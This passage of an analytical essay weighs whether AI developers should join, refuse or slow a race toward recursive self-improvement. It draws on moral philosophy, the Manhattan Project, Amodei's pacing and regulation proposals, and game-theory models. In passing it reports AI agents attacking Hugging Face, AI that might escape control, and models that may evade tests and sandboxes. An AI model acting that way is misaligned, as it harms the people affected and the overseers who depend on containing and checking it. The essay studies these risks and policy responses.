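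The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to talk, about one in seven. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as RSI, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. People who already think about RSI may worry about it more than other AI researchers. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude helped to sort the answers into some of them. The result is good evidence that the worry is common among people who study the subject, but it does not show that 80% of AI researchers share it.

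People can also worry about automated research without wanting to ban it. The 25 were split on red lines. Some said that the more precisely a rule defines the forbidden step, the less it captures the danger, and one company researcher thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Five clearly preferred transparency from companies to fixed limits. The prepared questions covered red lines and an international treaty, but not whether a developer should hold back while its rivals go ahead.

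### A job that somebody else will take

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says he isn't keen on the research either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will push the work along faster.

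A utilitarian judges acts by how much well-being they produce, and so would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He blamed an assumption he called negative responsibility, that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that is true, what George should do with his life can depend on how zealous another man is about weapons, and George's deepest convictions become one more item in the calculation. Williams thought this was an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments he lives by.

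Anthropic's argument is close to the older chemist's, that a reluctant person will do less harm than an eager one. But integrity is a better defence for a researcher than for a company. A job can go against Coxon's convictions, but a company has no inner life to protect, so its directors would have to defend a refusal mainly by how it helps other people.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences, either. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty people shot and offers to release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams accepted that Jim should probably do it, though he disliked that utilitarians found the answer obvious. If joining the race for RSI really would save a great many lives, a developer's position would be closer to Jim's than to George's.

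### Acts that seem to make no difference

Jonathan Glover had less sympathy for people who want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he criticised a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover suspected that someone who followed this principle strictly would care more about his own virtue than about the people who get hurt.

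Glover also thought people accept the "no difference" excuse far too easily. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit has taken, but the whole village still goes hungry. He argues that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

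A lot of AI research works like the second raid. One better training method or one more experiment brings RSI forward by very little, but on Glover's principle a contribution's small size does not excuse it. An AI researcher can also say that somebody else would have made the same improvement. For such cases, Glover advised looking at side effects, since one person's decision to take part can encourage the next person to do so, and this influence can build up.

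Derek Parfit went further in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the difference each of them made counts, neither did anything wrong, which Parfit found absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. By this reasoning, if two companies both started RSI, and either system alone would have escaped control, neither company could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

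A careful developer can reply that its work lowers the risk, whereas X's bullet did nothing for the victim. Parfit's principle doesn't refute this reply, and another of his examples supports taking replacements into account. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. One of them could instead save ten people elsewhere, and a fifth volunteer is ready to take his place. He should go because the miners will survive without him, even though his "share" of the hundred would have been 25 lives. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher at Anthropic should ask who would do the work if he left.

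Under Parfit's rule for joint efforts, people ought to play their part in helping others if they believe that enough of the group will do the same. A developer that is sure nobody else will hold back doesn't meet this condition, so the rule doesn't require it to refuse.

Even one person's effect may be too large to ignore. Parfit warned against dismissing tiny chances when many lives are at stake. If a researcher's work raises the chance that everyone dies by one in a million, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people is 8,000 lives. Lowering the chance by the same amount saves 8,000 lives on average. This calculation doesn't show whether Coxon should leave or Hubinger should stay, but it does show that neither choice is trivial.

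Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would say that a developer should not refuse if refusing makes a catastrophe more likely. They can count the results of what people do together, as Parfit does, and still hold that only results matter. Their critics think that what a person does himself also matters, apart from its results. Most people believe it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two, even though fewer people would die. A developer that starts RSI and loses control has caused the disaster, whereas one that refused has at most failed to prevent it.

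This gives a developer a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on forecasting what its rivals will do. But a strict version would require it to refuse even if it could halve the danger to everyone alive by proceeding. Many philosophers who accept such limits on what people may do also think the limits give way when the stakes are high enough, and the stakes here are among the highest possible.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

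Coxon also objected that a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". This objection is about who decides, and it would apply even if the developer's estimates were right.

People can't ask for consent from everyone they put at risk. Drivers, for example, expose pedestrians to a small risk of death without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most pedestrians also benefit from road transport and the law restrains drivers.

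Full RSI would have a harder time passing, since everyone would bear the risk while a few companies chose how much to take. Clune could answer that everyone would benefit from the cures. But if the system is just a company's prediction about what will be good for people, those people have no part in it.

OpenAI accepts something like this principle. It wrote in September that whether and how to proceed with RSI must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks", the Los Angeles Times reports. The limited evidence suggests that the public would be hard to persuade. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted work on superhuman AI banned or suspended until it was proven safe. That same week, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific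 consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". An advocacy group's poll in one country can't show what people worldwide think, but it gives developers no reason to presume consent.

The careful developer has a good answer: if a rival is going to expose everyone to the danger anyway, people benefit from a developer that reduces it, and so have reason to agree. In the earlier example, people might well accept a developer that cut their risk from 30% to 27.5%, though they would probably want someone other than the developer to check the figures first.

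### The physicist who left the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared Germany would build one and hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he was shocked that March to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned the Germans had given up on their bomb, and he asked to go home. People often describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

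Rotblat's colleagues had heard the same original justification, and most of them stayed. He recalled that some wanted to see whether the calculations were right and to leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide what to do with the bomb.

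The Allied atomic bomb project shows that work can continue after the rival that justified it has largely dropped out. Germany cut back its bomb research in 1942, but the Allies kept racing against it for more than two years before they found out, and by then they had new reasons to finish. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026), Coxon described a milder version of this at Anthropic, saying there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing ahead. A developer that uses its rivals to justify its work needs to keep checking what they are doing.

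But Rotblat worked on the bomb because he believed the rival was going ahead, so his example supports stopping when a rival stops rather than refusing whatever the rival does. He later decided that even this reason had been mistaken, because deterrence would not have worked on Hitler. His departure did not stop the bomb, which was first tested about seven months later.

He had more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation in 1995. Leaving the project surely gave him some authority, but he had decades to use it. Someone who refuses to work on RSI now may have much less time, because Coxon thinks it could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027.

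### If refusing leaves the world no safer

If a developer refuses, a worse one may win the race. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a critic's list of complaints about the company, including Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The worry applies to individuals too, because if everyone who shares Coxon's fears resigns, the people left to build RSI will be those who fear it least. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan also carries more weight because he still works there.

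Those who refuse can reply that giving something up makes a warning more believable. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a marketing stunt. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. It also criticized the post for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next, although his thread suggested agreements between American companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

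He gave up less than it first seemed. He kept valuable shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money", and promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations only after people mocked him for keeping them. The attention has not stopped anyone so far, and Coxon believes Anthropic may start RSI in 2027. A company that publicly gave up RSI would send a much stronger signal because it would lose much more, but a rival might take it as an invitation to speed up.

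The refusers have a reasonable answer to the objection that somebody else will do the work. Meta would have had little reason to offer researchers $100 million if it could easily replace them, so even a few dozen refusals could slow the whole field. The effect depends on who refuses, however. Coxon's pretraining work made models more capable, so his leaving removes some of the work that drives the race. If alignment researchers like Hubinger leave, the race may go on at the same speed with less safety work. This difference could justify both Coxon's leaving and Hubinger's staying, even if they agreed about everything else.

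Researchers who mean to refuse may have more influence now than they will after recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins. As AI takes over more of the research, each person who walks out slows the research less, and in full RSI the researchers would have no work left to withhold.

The last argument for refusing is that a rule without exceptions is harder to bend. If the rule is "do not start full RSI unless a rival is about to", every developer can claim the exception at once, based on guesses about what the others are doing in private. Conitzer adds that a clearly defined red line would give developers a clear point of decision, which is otherwise missing when research is handed over gradually. Even an imperfect line would force a developer to notice that it was crossing it, though the researchers who told Field and colleagues that precise lines miss the real danger are partly right.

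There is a precedent for refusing first and negotiating afterwards. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Nixon had also given up fairly little, since the United States still had nuclear weapons and its generals saw limited military use for biological ones. A leading developer would give up far more by renouncing RSI, and a rival that cheated might gain a permanent lead.

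## The case for going ahead only at a limited pace

Developers could take a middle course between racing to recursive self-improvement (RSI) and renouncing it, by letting AI help build AI only as fast as people can understand and check the results. Dario Amodei calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier progress so that safety work can keep up. AI-assisted research would continue, but full RSI would not start until people could check what it produced.

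Limiting the pace takes a deliberate choice, as Anthropic's experience with its own code shows. By June 2026, human review had become a bottleneck because Claude was writing code faster than people could review it. Anthropic had added an automated Claude reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The automated reviewer is useful, but it also moves people further from the work. A company in a race will usually want to remove any step that slows it down. Limiting the pace sometimes means keeping human review, because that is how people find out what the AI has done.

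### From a conditional offer to a proposed law

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described three possible futures. AI progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people set its direction and judge the results, or full recursive self-improvement might begin. They thought the second was most likely. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nobody could verify that, so the offer did not yet oblige Anthropic to do anything.

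They also said that a single developer could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front and would not start the wider public deliberation they thought was missing. A group of developers would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The group would also need to detect cheating, because a developer that cheated could take the lead, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

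*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter from July, called for pacing frontier AI development, and Amodei linked to it when he published his own plan on 12 September. He now thought RSI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Two developments over the summer had changed his mind: AI had begun to advance "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

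Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back, so the second step might require a limited exemption from it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that, until there is legislation, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

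Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Musk's support was weaker than it appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, because companies could still use unreleased models full-time to develop their successors.

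In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to prevent full RSI by law. In less than six months, Anthropic had gone from wanting the option to slow down to wanting a legal limit on the pace of development.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He says studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

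He has four jobs in mind for that time, as NDTV Profit lists them:

- "Operational excellence" means fixing weaknesses in monitoring, data, training environments and the sandboxes that are supposed to contain AI systems.
- Alignment research has to keep models safe as they become more capable.
- Interpretability research tries to reveal what happens inside a model and explain behaviour nobody expected.
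- Testing has to improve because powerful models may evade the tests.

A year could plausibly be enough to repair sandboxes and training environments. It is much harder to estimate how long interpretability will take, given that Amodei admits Anthropic understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models. Evan Hubinger admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so the time needed for that is also hard to estimate. An extra year or two might be enough, but nobody has shown that it would be.

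If researchers still have so much to learn from existing models, that is a better reason to slow down than to continue, because they could study those models for a year or two without building stronger ones. Amodei's best reply would be that some lessons don't transfer to stronger models. For example, Claude agents found a way for weak models to supervise stronger ones, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People may therefore have to build each new generation to learn how it behaves. This is a good reason not to stop forever, but it doesn't show that the next generation has to come soon.

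One of Amodei's reasons for not pausing is his belief that AI can be built safely. He argues that the right choices can make the risk of disaster "very small", and denies that developing AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

This view is in some tension with Anthropic's position in June, when the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible is consistent with the June position, since reliable verification still did not exist, but calling it undesirable is harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's worry about authoritarian states refers to a pause that China does not join, which would remove some of the conflict. If he is wrong, Anthropic has become less willing to pause while becoming more worried about what it is building.

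Amodei says the time would also let society deliberate about AI. This partly answers the complaint that developers are imposing a risk nobody agreed to. But people would have a real say only if they could still reject RSI after deliberating, and a plan that treats powerful AI as inevitable leaves them little room to do so.

### Five principles and a regulator

Amodei wants the law to cover companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles:

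1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government body or an approved third party would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
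3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered would have to admit evaluators and let them check whether its safety practices are adequate.
4. **A speed limit on RSI.** A frontier model with much greater capabilities could not help to improve its successors' capabilities for about 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this waiting period.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reached a certain level of capability, it would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

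Rules that apply only to a model's release would miss recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build the next one before anyone outside has seen it. Amodei therefore wants the law to apply inside the company. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that he sees it as a way to draw a principled line between extremes.

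Brivael Le Pogam, the startup founder who accused Amodei of letting incumbents write the rules, called this plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea and "Skynet with a press office", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thinks the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. That concern is reasonable, because an agency that can block training or prolong a wait could favour one company or punish another.

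Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model, and he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that followed every regulation would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. These safeguards help if the regulator is too lenient, but they do less for a company that the regulator treats unfairly, because stricter state laws and lawsuits can only add to its burdens. Such a company would need a quick way to appeal.

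The worry about incumbents is stronger for some of the principles than for others. A rich company can more easily afford audits and risk assessments, so these could make it harder for a small rival to reach the frontier. The waiting period may have the opposite effect. It would apply to models with much greater capabilities, so the leader would probably have to wait most often, while a challenger could catch up. That helps competition, but it also makes a less careful company more likely to take the lead.

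Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak. He thinks Meta, xAI or Anthropic could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law, SB 53, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The political scientist David Karpf made a similar objection to the September plan, in which Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly meets this objection by letting the authorities stop a model, though they cannot do that until Congress passes a law.

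### Whether a slower route ends in the same place

Many who would refuse RSI altogether think slowing down is not enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the race to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He took Amodei's September plan to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. Anthropic then announced an experimental waiting period of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

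He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once RSI takes off, reaching a critical level of capability would take another six generations of Claude. Over six generations, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would add 84 days, while the proposed law's waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. So the law could provide something like the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the experiment could not.

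These figures probably overstate how much progress a company would lose by waiting. During each wait, it could keep using its previous model to improve the next one, so 90 days of waiting would lose it less than 90 days of progress. Six generations is also only a guess. If RSI reached the critical level in three, the total wait would be half as long.

A more basic weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends whether or not anyone has understood the model. Amodei's other suggestion, checkpoints, is better. A model that reached a capability threshold could not be developed further or used until developers produced evidence of particular safety properties. Häggström's objection is therefore good against waiting periods but weaker against checkpoints that a model can fail. If the authorities always let the model through, his objection would hold against checkpoints too.

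Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders prefer a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's reply to the November essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." A ban would still require checkpoints, because someone would have to determine which systems people can control, preferably before a company finishes training them.

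It is also unclear how to limit the rate of progress. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement one. A waiting period between models is easy to measure, but a company could obey it and still make a bigger jump with each model.

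### Asking for limits while selling shares

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, answered the June essay by telling Anthropic, "you want the government to save us from... you." Outlook Business also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought the company was preparing for its share offering and accused it of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". Karpf said in September that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not enough to delay the offering.

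Marcus was right that no pause was coming, but Anthropic has since slowed down more than he expected. It delayed training its next model, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, though it had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month.

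Investors did not seem to mind the slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the second essay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Investors may have expected the slowdown to cost little, but the essay also included the good commercial news that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

Karpf concludes that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei largely agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." The share offering makes a law more necessary, because shareholders will now be watching how much each voluntary delay costs.

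### The time China would gain

People who want the United States to develop AI quickly object that slowing down would let China catch up. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, on the other hand, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold China back and exclude it from the global governance of AI. Both complaints have some basis, because Amodei wants American developers to slow down while their government restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

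These measures make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they give China a reason to reject the global agreement that is Amodei's third step. He welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. A hotline is far easier to agree on than a limit on progress, because neither country has to give up any capability.

The length of the slowdown matters a great deal. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two would use up that lead if China continued at full speed. But China might also slow down if it ran short of chips or if its developers depended on copying American models. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further alone. If Mowshowitz is wrong, the United States would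 need an agreement with China to delay for the year or two that Amodei wants without losing its lead, but it could still delay six weeks without one.

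## What game theory says about a race in which everyone bears the risk

Whether a rival would use a slowdown to catch up depends on what it stands to gain and what it expects others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. People who think nobody can stop the AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. If recursive self-improvement works like this, a developer that holds back alone only hurts itself.

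At an AI safety event in October, Conitzer heard some people describe RSI this way and others dispute it. He then built a small game to see who was right and found that the answer depends on how harmful RSI is and whether a second RSI effort adds to the danger of the first.

### Four versions of one game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, but its RSI also brings an expected harm of r to each player. (This r is unrelated to the r in Ord's growth model.) Expected harm is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity, so r can be greater than 1. For example, a 15% chance of a catastrophe ten times as bad as the benefit is good would make r 1.5.

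Conitzer first assumes that harms add up. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. He then assumes instead that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second effort adds no danger and each player gets 1 − r when both start. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

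| Harm | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, harms add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both gain |
| r = 3/4, harms add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| r = 3/2, harms add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Abstaining is dominant |
| r = 3/2, harms do not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag hunt |

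A choice is dominant if it is better whatever the other player does. When r is 1/4, starting is dominant and leaves both developers better off than if neither had started. But a bystander who bears the harm of both efforts and gets none of the benefit loses 1/2, as much as each developer gains.

When r is 3/4, starting is still dominant, but both players end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0. When r is 3/2 and harms add up, starting does a player more harm than good, even if the rival has already started. In that case, a developer that joined because "they will do it anyway" would hurt itself as well as everybody else.

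If the two players' harms don't add together, neither choice is dominant when r is 3/2. A player does better to abstain if its rival abstains and to start if its rival starts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Both abstaining and both starting are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Conitzer thinks this game is the closest to the argument developers sometimes make, that the danger will exist anyway, so they might as well have the benefits.

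Conitzer compares the race to two tenants sharing a duplex whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a candle in either half will burn the whole building down. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but a tenant whose neighbour lights them anyway gains nothing by going without. Conitzer thinks they could get into this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and carried on when only large ones were available. He suspects that AI developers are so used to pushing ahead with weaker systems that they expect each other to push ahead with recursive self-improvement too.

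### When harms partly add up

Conitzer says the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions, but he doesn't work out that case. We can extend his model to cover it by supposing that two RSI efforts together cause each player a harm of (1 + a)r, where a is between 0 and 1. The second effort adds some danger because its AI might escape control even if the first one's doesn't. It adds less than the first because both may share the same flaws, and because a catastrophe that has already happened leaves less to destroy.

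If both players start, each now gets 1 − (1 + a)r. The other payoffs stay the same, which gives three conditions:

- If the rival abstains, starting gives 1 − r and abstaining gives 0, so starting pays when r is below 1.
- If the rival starts, starting gives 1 − (1 + a)r and abstaining gives −r. The difference is 1 − ar, so starting pays when r is below 1/a.
- Both players are worse off than if neither had started when r is above 1/(1 + a).

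Together these conditions divide the possible values of r into four ranges.

| Range of r | Range if a = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + a) | Below 0.67 | Starting is dominant and both gain |
| 1/(1 + a) to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma: starting is dominant but harms both |
| 1 to 1/a | 1 to 2 | Stag hunt: "all race" and "all abstain" are both stable |
| Above 1/a | Above 2 | Abstaining is dominant |

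When a is 0.5 and r is 0.8, two racing developers get −0.2 each, but one that abstained alone would get −0.8. If r rises to 1.5, they get −1.25 each, which is still better than the −1.5 for abstaining alone. If r rises to 2.5, they get −2.75 each, and either could raise its payoff to −2.5 by stopping, even if the other continued.

The excuse that "they will do it anyway" therefore works only in some of these ranges. If r is above 2, a rival's decision to race is no reason to join. If r is below 1, a developer would start even if it knew that its rival would not, so the rival isn't its real reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might still sign an agreement, because a joint stop is better for both, but it would cheat if it could do so safely. The rival's choice determines what the developer should do only in the stag hunt. A developer that sincerely promises to stop if others stop is describing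 a stag hunt, and stopping would be in its own interest if it became sure that the others would stop.

How sure each side must be that its rival will abstain depends on how far the danger outweighs the benefit. If r is 1.5 and a is 0.5, abstaining is the better choice when the chance that the rival will abstain is above one in three. If r is only 1.1, the danger barely outweighs the benefit and that chance has to be above 82%, so a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race.

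*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, uses the probability of losing control of the AI to separate a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. In its model, two equal rivals race to build superintelligence, and the loser loses as much as the winner gains. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is above 10%. If losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But a reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

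How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect that border, because the border depends on what a player should do when its rival holds back. But the more a player fears losing, the more certain it must be that its rival will hold back before it will risk doing the same.

Conitzer's game probably makes joining look too attractive when the danger is very high, because it fixes the benefit at 1 regardless of how likely disaster is. If a rival's RSI were almost certain to kill everyone, a developer that joined would be very unlikely to survive to benefit. Someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky would therefore have little selfish reason to join, even if a second effort added no danger.

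### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, over superintelligence. It starts by assuming, as people who want to race do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

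If a rival's superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the work was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if people lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

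Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. A government that puts survival first would therefore build one. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government should hold back.

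In Katzke and Futerman's sample payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back too is above one in nine. This is why they think imperfect checks on compliance would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff when both hold back. If that were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one in two.

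*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects any agreement on mutual restraint to be "extremely unstable" because a country could easily break out of it and a lead of months might become permanent. These risks mean each country needs more assurance that the others are complying, but mutual restraint could still be stable if they had it. If no inspection could provide that much assurance, Aschenbrenner would be right in practice.

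Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the United States and China, but starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries sabotage each other instead. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike worsen the dilemma. When Root adds existential risks that build up over time, conditions for cooperation can appear. Root's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore partly about how much danger the two countries share.

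Mateusz thinks that even if superintelligence gave nobody a decisive advantage, the race could leave both countries worse off, in a Cold War stand-off with more destructive weapons. A country with a smaller lead might also find little use for it, just as the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s even though it feared losing its nuclear lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* claims that governments could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This claim is a more serious problem for the paper, because if companies reach RSI gradually through commercial research, there may never be a separate project for a country to renounce.

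Companies also weigh the risk differently from governments, because their shareholders receive much of the benefit while most of the harm would fall on other people. A company might behave as if r were 0.8 when a government responsible for the whole population would put it at 1.5. Two governments could then be in a stag hunt while their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case the governments would need to reassure each other, but they would have to bind their companies by law.

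### Rivals that are not alike

Two developers may disagree about r. Suppose a is 0.5, and one developer puts r at 0.8 and the other at 1.5. The confident developer will start whatever the other does. The worried one would much rather neither did, but because its estimate of r is below 2, it will start too if the other does. One confident developer is therefore enough to start a race that the other expects to be disastrous. A promise not to start wouldn't help, because the confident developer would want to break it. To hold back, it would need to see evidence that changed its estimate or face a rule it couldn't ignore.

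A developer may also race because it thinks it is the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". In this model, leading the race is better than following by

πself × V − I + D(πself − πrival),

where V is the value of winning, I is the cost of the investment and D is the damage from a catastrophe. The two π terms are the developer's estimates of the chance that its own AI and its rival's would be aligned. Suppose it gives itself 90% and its rival 80%, and thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. The last term is then as large as the whole prize.

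So the more such a developer fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to race. In Conitzer's game, by contrast, enough danger makes abstaining the better choice. The results differ because here the rival builds the AI if the developer doesn't.

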